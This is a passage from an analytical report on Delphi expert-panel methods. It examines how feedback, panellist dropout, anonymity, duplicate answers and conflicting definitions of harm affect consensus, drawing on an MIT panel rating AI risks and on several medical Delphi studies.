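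The groups in that study had almost no differences for the feedback to reconcile, and only about 15 professionals received each version, so the result is weak evidence about panels whose groups start far apart. MacLennan and colleagues suggest that separate feedback may be better for those panels, which fits the two cancer studies by Brookes and colleagues, where patients and professionals began with very different priorities.

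Facilitators differ in whose scores they show participants. Barrington, Young and Williamson (2021), in *Patient participation in Delphi surveys to develop core outcome sets*, reviewed 78 projects that included patients. Of the 48 that reported whose scores participants saw, 21 (44%) showed each group's results separately. The typical project had 2.7 professionals for every patient, so professionals would supply about 73% of the scores in a pooled average.

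### Who sat on the MIT panel

A panel on AI's impacts could include developers, officials, researchers and people affected by automated decisions. The MIT team's panel consisted mostly of researchers. Saeri and colleagues report employers for 227 of the 272 experts, of whom 45% worked at universities and 24% at other research organisations. Twelve people worked in government and nine at frontier AI companies. Of the 211 experts whose region the team recorded, 79% came from Europe or North America, while three people came from Latin America and the Caribbean and two from Africa. About 68% of the panel were men.

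Experts could join the panel only if they had at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions. Having been harmed by an AI system was not enough to qualify. When the panel rated AI users and the public as the most vulnerable groups, it was therefore mostly judging other people's exposure, as surgeons do when they rate what matters to patients. Few panelists worked for the AI developers and governance bodies that the panel held most responsible. The panel may well be right, but readers can't tell whether the developers and officials on it agreed.

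Separate figures for each group would not solve this because the groups are too small. If the nine people from frontier companies were spread evenly across the risks, about three of them would have rated a typical risk with 80 raters. Saeri and colleagues describe histograms of the experts' answers and mention no breakdown by employer or region, so those three answers would be very hard to notice. A facilitator who wants to show groups separately has to recruit enough people from each one at the start.

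Panellists rated only the risks they knew, so each risk had a different set of raters, and the team acknowledges that experts may be especially worried about their own fields. The ranking of the 24 risks therefore partly reflects who rated each one. Anyone with the data could reduce this problem by comparing two risks using only the people who rated both.

### Panellists who leave

A panel also changes as people drop out. Sinha, Smyth and Williamson (2011), in *Using the Delphi Technique to Determine Which Outcomes to Measure*, warn that people with minority opinions may be more likely to leave, in which case the final round overstates the consensus. *Individuals vs. BARD*, a test of an online system for group reasoning, cites Delphi studies that lost about 15%, 30% and 50% of their panels by the second round. The MIT panel did fairly well, keeping 79% of its members through all three rounds,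 as did Barrios and colleagues, who kept 81%.

Even that much dropout can decide whether an item reaches consensus. Suppose 100 people start and 79 finish, and 72 of the finishers (91%) agree on an item. If all 21 who left would also have agreed, the figure for the full panel would be 93%. If none would have, it would be 72%. With a 90% threshold, the item reaches consensus in the first case but falls well short in the second. Researchers could publish this range for every item from data they already have.

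Groups can also shrink at different rates. Barrios and colleagues kept 86% of their psychiatrists but 63% of their social workers, who fell from 57 to 36. This did not affect the feedback, because each profession had its own panel. In a pooled panel, the psychiatrists' views would have gained weight without anyone changing their mind. In the studies that Fish and colleagues analysed, patients dropped out at a higher rate than professionals in the anal cancer study (26% against 15%) and at a lower rate in the prostate study (8% against 13%). Across the projects that Barrington and colleagues reviewed, patients and professionals returned for round two at nearly the same rate.

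Researchers can check for bias by comparing the first-round answers of people who dropped out and people who stayed. *STrengthening the Reporting Of Pharmacogenetic Studies*, a project to write a reporting guideline, plotted each participant's average first-round score separately for the two groups. *Development of a checklist of standard items for processing individual participant data*, a plan for another Delphi study, goes further. The team intends to invite everyone to round two, including people who missed round one, and to test whether the final list changes when they count only some of the respondents.

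MacLennan and colleagues found that 13 people who left had an average score of 6, against 5.8 for those who stayed. This small difference is only partly reassuring, because 13 is a small number and an average over 79 outcomes measures how generous a person's ratings are, not how unusual. Someone who gives 9 where the rest of the panel gives 3, and 3 where it gives 9, can have the same average as everyone else. A better test would be to measure how far each person's ratings are from the group's median on each item, and check whether the people furthest away leave more often.

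It also matters when people leave. Someone who leaves after round one may never have opened the second questionnaire, and so may not know that they are in a minority. If disagreement drives people out, the effect should be clearest among those who leave after seeing feedback. Barrios and colleagues could not have tested for this effect among people who left after round one, because that round produced no ratings. The MIT team collected ratings in all three rounds, so its data could be used to test for the effect among the 58 people who left, if the files identify them.

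The MIT study lost far more people before it began. The team invited 826 experts from its database and from colleagues' nominations, and 163 of them (20%) completed the survey. The rest of the panel, about 109 people, apparently came through a public self-nomination form and professional networks. The team cautions that volunteers may have been more worried than their peers. Comparing leavers with stayers can't test this, because the 663 invited experts who never completed the survey left no ratings. The team could have asked them a single question, such as how likely they thought a catastrophe was by 2030, and compared their answers with the panel's.

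## What does anonymity change?

The patients in the cancer trials never learned which surgeon had given which score. Researchers have tested this anonymity far less than feedback. No trial seems to have randomly assigned people to anonymous and named versions of the same Delphi study, though trials have randomised other features. MacLennan and colleagues varied whose scores participants saw, and Del Grande and Kaczorowski, in *Rating versus ranking in a Delphi survey*, compared two ways of asking the question.

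The direct evidence on anonymity comes from experiments in which small groups typed to one another at computers. Hiding members' names made the groups more critical but did not measurably improve their decisions.

### Hidden from whom?

A Delphi study can be anonymous in several ways. The facilitator may hide who gave which answer, or who is on the panel. Responses may also reach the facilitator without names, and the final report may omit names.

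Delphi studies differ in who can see which panellist gave which answer. In the *Protocol for developing an evidence-based expert consensus on efficacy evaluation*, a plan for a Delphi study on tic disorders in children, panellists never learn one another's identities, but a steering committee can see each person's answers. The final paper will name the whole panel without revealing who answered what. *Expert Consensus Develops Multidisciplinary Pathway for Cancer Pain Management in Italy* describes a stricter arrangement in which the researchers received only totals.

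The Italian arrangement gives panellists the most protection, but it would make a multi-round study harder to run. The facilitator couldn't ask someone to explain an unusual answer, and would depend on the survey software to match each person's answers across rounds. The Italian team had allowed for two rounds but needed only one, so it didn't face this difficulty.

Because the arrangements differ so much, the reporting guideline *ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document (ACCORD) explanation and elaboration* recommends that researchers state where anonymity applied, to whom, and how they guaranteed it. The table gives these details for two of the AI panels.

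| What a study can hide | MIT panel | European panel |
|---|---|---|
| Who gave which answer, from other panellists | Yes. Panellists saw histograms and comments without names | Yes. Panellists saw only general findings |
| Who is on the panel, from other panellists | Not entirely. Panellists could nominate colleagues | Yes, according to the researchers |
| Identities, from the facilitator | Unclear. The team describes the answers as collected anonymously, but the software pre-filled each person's earlier ones | No. The researchers needed to know who had answered both rounds |
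| Identities, from the public | No for most panellists, but their answers carry no names | Yes. Quotations carry only a respondent number |

Ojanen and colleagues acknowledge that their survey was "not completely anonymous" for the reason given in the table. In the British study, Ipsos's interviewers knew who the experts were. The experts received no feedback, so what they knew about one another hardly mattered.

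The MIT panel is the most complicated case because Saeri and colleagues removed identifying details from the answers, but many panellists then became co-authors of the paper. The paper has 188 authors, including a core research team of five, and its acknowledgements name another 54 panellists. Even if all the other 183 authors sat on the panel, at least 35 of the 272 experts remain unnamed, and the acknowledgements confirm that some chose this.

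Naming participants can make their answers less anonymous. The paper lists its authors' employers, and its breakdown of the panel shows only two or three people from some regions. If the public data files record region or employer beside the ratings, a determined reader could work out who gave some of them.

### The case for hiding names, and against

Supporters of anonymity expect it to reduce deference, make it easier for panellists to change their minds, and lead them to say things they would not say under their own names. The ACCORD guidance adds that an idea gets a fairer hearing when nobody can reject it because of who proposed it.

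Some evidence suggests that anonymity makes people more candid. Howard, Barrett and Frick (2010), in *Anonymity to promote peer feedback*, studied 72 trainee teachers who critiqued websites their classmates had designed. Two classes gave feedback anonymously, and three used their real names. The anonymous students were about five times more likely to give substantive criticism. The study compared whole classes, so other differences between them could explain part of the gap.

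Anonymity stops panellists from deferring to a famous professor, but it also stops them from giving extra weight to someone who has run the kind of system under discussion. According to *The impact of anonymity on perceptions of source credibility* (2007), anonymity in electronic meetings may make a source less credible and less influential. This matters for Delphi studies because the rounds seem to improve accuracy most when panellists learn from one another's reasons. If panellists discount unsigned reasons, anonymity may protect them from a professor's bad argument but also lead them to dismiss an engineer's good one.

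Anonymous panellists may also put in less effort, since nobody can credit or blame them for their answers. Sackman thought the arrangement let everyone escape responsibility, because the director can present the result as the group's opinion, each panellist can blame the others for findings he dislikes, and the client can claim to have had nothing to do with it.

### Experiments with and without names

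In *Social processes and group decision making*, Postmes and Lea pooled 12 experiments with 1,432 participants in 332 groups. All the groups used software that let members type comments to one another during a meeting. In most of the experiments, some groups saw a name on each comment and others did not.

The table shows the effect of anonymity as a correlation, where 0 means no effect, 0.1 is small and 0.5 is large. A positive number means anonymous groups scored higher.

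| Outcome | Experiments | Effect of anonymity |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the decision | 8 | −0.02 |
| Number of original solutions | 10 | 0.12 |
| Satisfaction | 7 | −0.01 |
| Participants' rating of the system's effectiveness | 3 | −0.28 |
| Total number of comments | 9 | 0.17 |
| Number of critical remarks | 6 | 0.51 |

The first three effects could easily be chance. For decision quality, the 95% interval runs from −0.14 to 0.12, which is consistent with a small benefit but not a large one. The clearest result is the increase in critical remarks, but that criticism didn't lead to better decisions.

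Earlier reviews had found that groups using discussion software made better decisions than groups that met without it. Postmes and Lea infer that something other than anonymity explains this advantage, perhaps that everyone can type at once or that the software structures the discussion.

These experiments are a weak test of anonymity in the situations where it should matter most. The groups had formed only for the experiment and generally met for no more than 40 minutes, and their members had no boss in the room or reputation to protect. A null result in such groups doesn't show that anonymity is useless to a junior official who disagrees with a minister's adviser.

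The extra criticism may not carry over to Delphi studies either, because Delphi panellists almost always work apart. Anonymous groups made more critical remarks in all four comparisons where group members could see one another. Where they couldn't, anonymity increased criticism in two comparisons and decreased it in one. The decrease came from an experiment that varied both anonymity and distance. In that experiment, hiding names raised criticism among people sitting together and lowered it among people sitting apart.

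Postmes and Lea also question the idea that anonymity frees people from the group. They cite an analysis of 60 studies, by Postmes and another colleague, that found some evidence that anonymity can strengthen a group's influence. One explanation is that people who can't see the other members as individuals see only the group. A panellist might ignore a histogram's tallest bar if she knew that three of the people behind it had never worked on the subject, but without names she sees only that most of the panel disagrees with her. The transport planning class in the fake-histogram experiment moved towards a distribution that showed no names.

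### Hiding the author or hiding the panel

Most of these experimenters hid only who wrote each comment. Kahai, Avolio and Sosik (1995), in *Meeting Impacts of Two Types of EMS Anonymity*, also tested the effect of not knowing who is in the group. They put 231 students into groups of four and had them discuss a statement about AIDS policy, such as a proposal for widespread mandatory testing, by computer for 20 minutes.

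In some groups, the students knew the other members and saw a name on every comment. In others, they knew the members but not who had written what. In the rest, they knew neither. This was possible because two groups sat in the room at once, and nobody knew which of the other students were in their own group.

The researchers measured how much each group typed, and separated groups whose members had agreed before the discussion from groups whose members had not. The table shows the effect of each arrangement compared with groups that saw names. Positive numbers mean people wrote more.

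| Arrangement | Members agreed at first | Members disagreed at first |
|---|---|---|
| Members known, comments unsigned | 0.32 | −0.32 |
| Members unknown, comments unsigned | −0.04 | 0.52 |

When group members disagreed, hiding only who wrote each comment made people write less, while also hiding who was in the group made them write more. Kahai and colleagues suggest that when people who have met their group read unsigned disagreement, they become more aware of an audience that may judge them. People who don't know who is in their group have no particular audience to fear.

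The same distinction applies to Delphi panels. Most panels on AI's impacts will disagree, so a facilitator who circulates a list of members before the first round, perhaps to show how distinguished the panel is, recreates the conditions that discouraged people from writing.

However, the finding is fragile. The analysis included only 55 groups, and the researchers did not assign disagreement at random. They report very strong statistical significance, but a rough calculation suggests much less certainty. With 55 groups, each coefficient should have a standard error of about 0.15, and the error is larger in the two subgroups of 25 and 30. The reversals in the table are then only about two standard errors wide. Moreover, the outcome was the amount of writing, and more writing need not make a group's answer better.

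Kahai, Avolio and Sosik's *Effects of source and participant anonymity and difference in initial opinions* (1998) appears to be a later report of the same experiment. They again found that the effects depended on the type of anonymity and on whether members had disagreed at first. This applied to agreement after the discussion as well as to participation and satisfaction. When they tested the usual explanation, that anonymity makes people less inhibited, it didn't account for the effect on participation. Part of the effect seemed to arise because anonymous people paid more attention to the task and less to one another.

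Anonymity may also change how people argue without changing whether they agree. Lauretta McLeod (2000), in *Anonymity and consensus in computer-supported group decision making*, compared anonymous and named groups that had to reach a consensus, and found no significant difference in how many succeeded. The anonymous groups wrote more persuasive messages, spent more effort on managing the discussion and invented ways to label one another, which seems to have made up for some of what anonymity took away. Delphi panellists have fewer chances to do this because they can't reply to one another directly and the facilitator decides which reasons to pass on.

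### Face-to-face groups that vote in private

Researchers have also compared Delphi studies with the nominal group technique. Members of a nominal group sit together and write down their ideas in silence, then present them in turn, discuss them and vote privately. Boje and Murnighan's face-to-face groups, which did worst in their experiment, used this technique.

We can't attribute their poor result to the lack of anonymity. Both methods keep votes private and differ mainly in whether people know who gave each reason. But they also differ in whether people speak or write, whether they can ask questions, how long they have to think, and whether a talkative member can take up the time. Any of these differences could make one method more accurate than the other.

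The older comparisons with ordinary meetings have the same problem, and their results conflict. Sackman reviewed three of them. Dalkey found that anonymous groups did slightly better on almanac questions, but the difference could have been chance. Farquhar (1970) had groups estimate a complex software task, and the groups that met did substantially better. Campbell (1966) had graduate students forecast 16 economic indicators, and the Delphi groups did better.

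Sackman objected that Campbell's meetings had no leader, spent a fixed time on each indicator and had to poll members openly after every round. A well-chaired committee might have done better. Sackman also thought it unfair to the meetings that Dalkey had chosen his groups' leaders at random. These objections show how much the result depends on the kind of meeting, though they don't show that meetings are better.

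A more useful comparison would vary only whether panellists know one another's names. The closest existing practice is a compromise in ExpertLens, RAND's online system, where panellists rate the questions, discuss the results on an anonymous message board and rate them again. Khodyakov (2023) explains in *Generating evidence using the Delphi method* that panellists often want to know something about one another so that they can put the answers in context. ExpertLens therefore usually shows whether a comment came from a researcher, a policymaker or a clinician, but not the person's name. A facilitator could test whether knowing a commenter's background changes the answers by showing these roles to a randomly chosen half of a panel and hiding them from the other half.

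### Candour and self-interest on AI panels

People on an AI panel risk different things by being candid. An employee of an AI company who gives a 20% chance of catastrophe may contradict their employer in public, and may break a confidentiality agreement by explaining why. An official may contradict government policy. A well-known critic of AI could lose the respect of allies by admitting that a danger has receded. Experiments on students with little to lose can't show how large these risks are.

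Some of the MIT panel's comments would have been hard for an official to sign. One expert wrote that governments were already choosing to use AI to discriminate against minorities on a large scale. Another cited press reports about a Meta chatbot's sexual conversations with minors. We can't know whether either expert would have written the same comment under their own name.

The drawback of this protection is that readers can't allow for a writer's interests. For example, two comments published by the MIT team argue that responsibility for a risk lies mainly with the companies that deploy AI systems, not with those that develop the models. One, about privacy, begins by saying that the writer speaks from "deployer-side experience". This makes the argument more convincing, because the writer is accepting blame on behalf of his or her own side. The other, about security, calls it "wrong-headed"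 to put the responsibility on model developers but doesn't mention the writer's employer. It would be ordinary self-defence if it came from a developer and another admission if it came from a deployer, and readers can't tell which it is.

Saeri and colleagues take the opposite view, writing that collecting answers anonymously and reporting them in aggregate limits the influence of individual interests. Averaging does limit one person's influence. On a risk with 80 raters, someone who answers 100% instead of 10% raises the average by only about one percentage point. But this protection comes from averaging, not anonymity, and it fails if raters share an interest. If all 80 lean five points in the same direction, the average is off by five points.

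Sackman thought such shared leanings were common, because panellists usually want their own field to look important. He cited a 1973 Delphi study of multinational computer systems by Nanus, Wooten and Borko, who admitted that their 56 eminent panellists were probably inclined to promote the subject. Specialists in AI risk may have a similar leaning, although their greater worry could equally come from knowing more.

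Publishing panellists' names lets readers look for shared interests without revealing anyone's answers. The MIT author list includes an employee of Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which paid for the study. The team declares that nobody with a competing interest helped design or analyse it. Readers can consider this connection only because the paper lists affiliations, though they can't tell whether he sat on the panel or what he answered.

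Showing roles during the study, as ExpertLens does, would give panellists similar help, but it preserves anonymity only if each role includes enough people. The European panel had one industry respondent in its second round, so the label "industry" would have identified that person to anyone who knew they had taken part. The respondent numbers on that study's quotations create a smaller risk of the same kind, because a reader can collect everything published from one respondent and may recognise the person from their combined views.

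### Duplicate and machine-written answers

Anonymity also makes it easier for one person to answer several times, and a few extra answers can shift the average on questions with few raters. Suppose the genuine experts give a risk an average 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, and someone submits three extra questionnaires with an answer of 80% on each. If there are 34 genuine raters, as the MIT panel had for environmental harm, the average rises to 20%. If there are 163, as it had for lack of transparency, the average rises to 16%. The median would probably hardly move in either case.

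The risk depends on how people join. An invitation to a known work address ties each questionnaire to a real person, but a public form doesn't. The MIT team used a public form alongside its invitations. Screening questions at the start of the survey would turn away ineligible people who answered honestly, but not those prepared to lie. Most of the panellists were later named as authors, so anyone can look up their affiliations and research records. Outsiders can't check the unnamed panellists this way, though nothing suggests that they weren't genuine.

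Language models make fake panellists harder to spot. A facilitator could once treat a fluent, specialised explanation as a sign that a real expert had written it. A current model can write such an explanation for any rating and vary the wording so that several questionnaires seem to come from different people.

Genuine experts can cause a subtler problem by asking a language model to write their reasons. In an ordinary survey, the researchers lose one independent opinion for each person who does this. In a Delphi study, the facilitator also passes the text on to the other panellists. If five panellists consult the same model, the others may read five similar arguments and think five people reached the same conclusion independently. The MIT team discloses its own use of language models, but not any use by panellists.

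Checking identities would catch someone who answers four times, but not a real expert who copies an AI model's answer. To catch the expert, the facilitator needs to be able to ask the writer what experience or evidence lies behind a comment. This is possible in a study like the European one, which hid names from the panel and the public but not from the researchers, but it would not have been possible in the Italian study, whose researchers could not tell who had written what.

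## What happens when participants disagree about what counts as an impact?

Even candid experts can answer two different questions without noticing. One panellist may rate all the harm that involves an AI system, while another rates only the harm that would not have happened without it. Both ratings go into the same histogram, and panellists move their ratings closer together after seeing it.

In their written comments, the MIT panellists disagreed about the baseline for measuring harm, the threshold for a catastrophe, who can be harmed, what causes the harm, and whether benefits offset it.

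### Compared with what, and how much?

One of the 24 risks was that AI works less well for some groups of people than for others. A panellist in the study by Saeri and colleagues gave the example of eGFR, a statistical estimate of how well a person's kidneys work. Some versions overestimate kidney function in certain groups of patients, who are then less likely to receive a transplant and more likely to die waiting for one. The panellist suggested that this causes dozens to hundreds of deaths a year, then asked what to compare that number with, since the alternative might be an expensive blood test that the same patients' insurance would not cover.

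The rating depends heavily on the choice of comparison. Over five years, the total would probably pass 100 deaths, which is severe on the team's scale. If the patients would have fared just as badly without the formula, the extra harm is close to zero, which is negligible. The exchange of comments did reveal the problem, since the panellist had read in the feedback that other experts were also unsure how to judge harm. But the published scale has no baseline, so panellists had to choose their own.

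Comments on false information show the same split. One panellist pointed to the worldwide cost of misinformation during the Covid pandemic and doubted that anyone could keep AI's share below $100 billion over five years. Another doubted that the public was extremely vulnerable, because people already absorb misinformation from television news and AI adds less than one might think. The first was rating severity and the second vulnerability, but both ratings depend on the choice of baseline, so the two panellists could agree on the facts about AI and misinformation and still give very different ratings.

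The threshold for a catastrophe caused a similar problem, because panellists could read the raised minimum of $100 billion in financial losses in two ways. Three published comments put the threshold at about $20 billion, two of them specifying "per year", which matches $100 billion spread over the forecast's five years. Whoever wrote them (the similar wording suggests one person) seems to have added up all the losses in the period and concluded that AI-enabled scams and cyberattacks had already crossed the threshold. A panellist who pictured a single $100 billion disaster would see the same losses as many smaller events, and could reasonably give catastrophe a low probability. The published scale lists sums of money but has no rule on whether to add losses together.

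The thresholds may also differ in severity across types of harm. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that a permanent authoritarian regime might be closer in gravity to 100 million deaths than to the 1 million on their scale. Panellists thinking about political harm may therefore have applied a much stricter test than those thinking about economic harm.

### Who can be harmed, and by what?

Another of the 24 risks was the mistreatment of AI systems that might be able to suffer. The severity scale had columns for harm to people, property, institutions and the environment, but none for harm to an AI system, so the team told panellists to adapt the column for human and civil rights. The panellists found this difficult, and their comments show that they were rating different things. One thought it almost certain that no harm would occur, but added that if AI systems could suffer, the suffering might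 far exceed that of all factory farming. Another expected people to be harmed by the bad decisions of those who wrongly believe that AI systems have feelings.

Saeri and colleagues left the AI welfare ratings out of their figures and warned readers not to take the low scores as a judgment that the issue is unimportant. They still count AI welfare in their headline results. Because it scored low, it is probably not among the 18 risks with at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, so "18 of 23" would describe the interpretable ratings better than "18 of 24". Their statement that all 24 risks have at least a 5% chance also includes the uninterpretable AI welfare rating. They add that the study probably undercounts harm to animals for the same reason.

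Panellists also disagreed about who counts as vulnerable. The panel's median answer was that AI users are highly vulnerable to attacks on AI systems. One panellist objected that attackers target developers and the companies that deploy AI, while users merely suffer the consequences. The team had defined vulnerability as a combination of exposure and sensitivity, so a group that is sensitive but not exposed had no obvious rating.

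Others disagreed about whether to blame AI or the people using it. One compared AI developers to knife makers, who would end up selling only blunt knives if society held them responsible for knife crime. Another argued that chatbot makers are no more responsible for protecting call-centre workers than solar-cell makers are for protecting coal miners. A third wrote that most toxic content appears because users prod the AI into producing it. These comments concern responsibility, but the same reasoning could lower a severity rating, since a panellist who blames the user may not see the harm as an impact of AI. Saeri and colleagues think disagreements about responsibility are largely about values, which more data would not settle.

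The choice of cause also affects which risk a harm counts towards. One panellist attributed a teenager's suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT largely to competition between companies, which encourages them to build chatbots that keep people talking. Another entered deaths from AI-assisted drones in Ukraine under "dangerous capabilities", although the team's paper puts harm that requires a human to use AI as a weapon under "weapons and cyberattacks". One panellist cited the Boeing crashes under "lack of transparency", though most engineers would blame them on conventional flight software. Someone else rated "lack of transparency" low because they thought its consequences belonged under other headings.

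### Can gains cancel losses?

Some panellists wanted to weigh AI's harms against its benefits, but the scale did not allow this. One called the question about inequality and unemployment severely flawed. If 200 graphic designers who each earn $50,000 a year lose a year's work, the $10 million loss counts as substantial, even if everyone else enjoys abundant digital art. If a million software engineers who each earn $100,000 a year lose a year's work, the $100 billion loss counts as catastrophic, even if society as a whole flourishes. Under the original $10 billion floor for a catastrophic loss, 100,000 engineers losing a year's work would have counted.

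The panellist who described the kidney formula asked a similar question about companies. If a biased system costs some firms money and others gain from it, do the losses and gains cancel out?

A panellist who subtracts the gains from the harms and finds a net benefit can only answer "negligible", the lowest point on the scale. The subtraction also requires a judgment about whose gains count, since cheap digital art does not replace an unemployed designer's income. Two panellists could therefore predict the same job losses and benefits but disagree about whether society had suffered a harm.

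### A consensus of two readings

In an invented example, ten panellists rate, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (extreme), how much harm biased credit-scoring software does to loan applicants. All ten believe that the software wrongly refuses a great many people and that human loan officers would have wrongly refused almost as many. Seven rate the total harm and answer 5, while the other three rate the extra harm compared with loan officers and answer 2.

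After seeing the histogram, two of those three change their ratings to 4. The table uses the stricter version of the MIT team's consensus rule, which requires 90% of ratings to be within one point of the median and more than 60% to be on it. The lower half of the table shows the same ten people with the two readings swapped, so seven rate the extra harm and three rate the total.

| Panel | Answers | Mean | Median | Within one point of the median | Consensus? |
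|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven rate total harm, before feedback | seven 5s, three 2s | 4.1 | 5 | 70% | No |
| Seven rate total harm, after feedback | seven 5s, two 4s, one 2 | 4.5 | 5 | 90% | Yes |
| Seven rate extra harm, before feedback | seven 2s, three 5s | 2.9 | 2 | 70% | No |
| Seven rate extra harm, after feedback | seven 2s, two 3s, one 5 | 2.5 | 2 | 90% | Yes |

One study would report a consensus that the harm is extreme, and the other a consensus that it is minor, even though the panellists hold identical beliefs about the software. The two people who moved to 4 also gave an answer that matches neither of their beliefs, since they think the total harm is a 5 and the extra harm a 2. If the facilitator had asked about total harm and extra harm separately, all ten would have agreed on both answers in the first round.

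Identical ratings can also hide a disagreement about the facts. One panellist may think the software wrongly refuses few people and rate the total harm as 2. Another may think it wrongly refuses a huge number of people, but hardly more than loan officers do, and rate the extra harm as 2. A histogram would show them in perfect agreement, so neither has any reason to explain their answer.

Panellists in the European study seem to have given similar scores while worrying about different impacts. Ojanen and colleagues asked their first-round panel how risky AI would be over the next two decades. The average was 3.95 out of 5, with a standard deviation of only 0.65, so most answers were close to "significant". The written comments revealed a split that the scores didn't show, between panellists concerned about harm to society in the near or medium term and those concerned about threats to humanity's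 long-term survival.

### Decisions before the first rating

A facilitator can settle some of these disagreements without the panel noticing, by merging similar suggestions or dropping rare ones when writing the questionnaire. A cut-off for dropping rare suggestions can look neutral but have very different effects on different panels.

In their five schizophrenia studies, Barrios and colleagues kept only the categories that at least 5% of the panel had named in the open first round. The table shows how many panelists had to name a category in each study for it to be kept.

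| Panel | People in round one | Mentions needed to keep a category |
|---|---|---|
| Psychiatrists | 352 | 18 |
| Psychologists | 175 | 9 |
| Nurses | 101 | 6 |
| Occupational therapists | 92 | 5 |
| Social workers | 57 | 3 |

Barrios and colleagues had each panel rate only the problems that enough of its members had named. Three social workers were enough to keep a problem on their panel's list, while 17 psychiatrists were too few on theirs. The cut-off was practical, since even the shortened lists were long. But a frequency rule keeps the problems that come to mind most easily. On an AI panel, it would tend to remove impacts on small groups and impacts that few people have thought of yet.

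Merging items can also affect which ones are dropped. Suppose four members of a panel of 100 write that people cannot appeal an automated refusal, and four others write that nobody explains the refusal. If the two items are kept separate, each has 4% support and is dropped. Merging them into "no accountability for automated refusals" produces one item with 8% support, which stays in, but the panel can no longer say which of the two problems matters more.

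The MIT team chose an existing list partly because its designers meant it to cover every risk without overlap, but the team concedes that some categories overlap and others combine very different threats. "Weapons and cyberattacks", for example, includes both national weapons programmes and individuals who misuse ordinary AI tools.

How finely a list divides a subject can change which concern comes first. Weapons and cyberattacks led the MIT panel's vote on top concerns with 26.8%. "Disinformation and influence" got 22.1%, and "loss of consensus reality", which covers filter bubbles and personalised misinformation, got 21.6%. Merged, these two would have had between 22.1% and 43.7%, depending on how many people chose both, and would have come first unless more than three-quarters of the people who chose one also chose the other. Splitting weapons from cyberattacks could have pushed both down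 the list.

The European questionnaire did combine disinformation, filter bubbles and targeted election advertising in one option, and 45.5% of the panel chose it among their top three. The comparison is only suggestive, because the European panel was small and was asked only about risks to democratic societies.

The accuracy experiments are little help in understanding disagreements over what counts as an impact. An almanac question, such as how many telephones there are in Africa, leaves little room for dispute over what to count. Rowe and Wright also observe that laboratory studies are especially likely to skip the open first round, and that such shortcuts limit how far their findings apply elsewhere.

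### Do the measures create the impacts?

Some researchers who study algorithmic impact assessments think this problem goes deeper than careless wording. In these assessments, a system's developer tries to anticipate its harms before release, then publishes the findings or reports them to a regulator. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021) looked at the history of impact assessments in other fields and concluded that impacts are an "evaluative construct". On this view, people suffer harms, and assessors turn some of those harms into impacts by deciding what to record and how.

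Metcalf and colleagues warn that organisations may end up with measures that make sense to managers but are far removed from what people experience. Watkins, Moss and colleagues add in *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* that deciding what counts is an ethical choice, because it puts some communities' concerns ahead of others'. The MIT study's AI-welfare item fits this account. It scored low partly because the scale had no suitable column, and a team with a different scale would have reported a different impact.

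Harms exist whether or not anyone measures them. A patient can die waiting for a kidney even if no assessment counts the death. Metcalf and colleagues can accept this, because they advise assessors to construct impacts as close as possible to "actual harms", which makes sense only if harms exist apart from the measures. Their argument is about which harms an assessment includes, and it doesn't imply that assessors invent them.

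The argument is also much stronger for some impacts than for others. Deaths on a transplant waiting list would show up in hospital records under almost any scheme, though people could still disagree about how many the formula caused. Nobody can count cases of "loss of consensus reality" until someone decides what qualifies.

Asking people about impacts without giving them a list reduces the facilitator's influence but does not remove it. In *Anticipating Impacts* (2023), Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger criticise expert-led frameworks for limiting the range of perspectives. They had 119 news consumers, technology developers and content creators write short stories about how generative AI might affect the news, without showing them a framework. But they asked for "risks or negative impacts" five years ahead, not benefits. They also briefed participants on the technology's inaccuracy and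 biases, which may have suggested some of the answers, and then sorted the stories into themes, much as a Delphi facilitator merges items.

In Britain, people's answers about AI skills seem to have depended on how skill was defined. Seaman, Douglas and Radukic (2026), in another report from the Ipsos project on AI skills, describe workshops in which 105 people from seven industries generally thought that AI tools were already easy to use. In the project's survey of the public, only 21% were confident in their ability to use AI in daily life. Seaman and colleagues suggest that the results differed because workshop participants thought of skill as getting the desired output from an AI product, while the survey asked about a wider set of skills.

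This explanation is plausible but untested, since the groups also had different members and answered different questions. According to the same report, workshop participants were *less* confident than members of the public in the project's discussion groups, because they worried about business secrets and customer data. The workshops therefore look more or less confident than the public depending on the comparison. Ipsos would have had to give both groups the same definition to find out how much it matters.

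### Agreeing on the question first

A facilitator can reduce these problems by adding a round on definitions before panellists rate any impacts. Panellists would receive a few borderline cases, such as the kidney formula, the unemployed designers and the user who prods a chatbot into abuse, and say whether each counts as an impact of AI and how large it is. Their answers would show where their interpretations differ.

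The purpose of the study often settles which reading to adopt, so the panel need not vote on it. A hospital choosing between the kidney formula and a blood test needs to know the difference in deaths between them, while a government that wants to compensate patients needs to know how many the formula harmed. Voting is also a poor way to decide questions such as whether an AI system can be harmed, because it discards the minority's reading. For such questions, the facilitator can keep both readings and collect ratings for each.

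Pilot testing is an easier alternative, but it can miss differences in how people read an item. The MIT team's six testers caught the low threshold for financial loss, but they also gave the team confidence in its brief description of "pragmatic mitigations", which panellists may have read differently. Part of the problem is the small number of testers. If 30% of a panel would read an item in an unexpected way, the chance that none of six randomly chosen testers would is 0.7^6, or about 12%. If 10% of the panel would, the chance is about 53%.

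An extra round takes time, and some panellists may drop out. A facilitator who can't add one could instead put a tick box beside each rating for panellists to show whether they mean total harm or extra harm. In the credit-scoring example, the tick box would have revealed the seven-to-three split at once, and the feedback could have included a separate histogram for each reading.

### Splitting items and separating scales

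Splitting an item means asking a separate question for each reading. The kidney formula would need one question about deaths among patients whose kidney function it overestimates, and another about how many of those who died would have lived with a named alternative. Responsibility could also be split. The MIT team defined it as a mixture of obligation, capability and causal influence but asked for a single rating, so a panellist who thought that governments had a duty to act but had not caused the harm had to average the two.

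More detailed questions quickly add to panellists' work. On average, panellists in the MIT study claimed to know about eight of the 24 risks. For each risk, they were asked for 21 ratings of vulnerability and seven of responsibility, so a typical panellist who answered everything gave nearly 240 ratings, plus two sets of severity estimates for each risk. Splitting responsibility into its three parts would add about 120 ratings, and asking for both total and extra harm would double the severity estimates. Saeri and colleagues say they rejected a finer division of the risks because three rounds of it would have been too much for the panel.

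Splitting every item is unrealistic, but a definitions round could identify the few that participants interpret most differently. The facilitator would also have to avoid comparing split items with unsplit ones in a vote on top concerns, because splitting an item can divide its votes.

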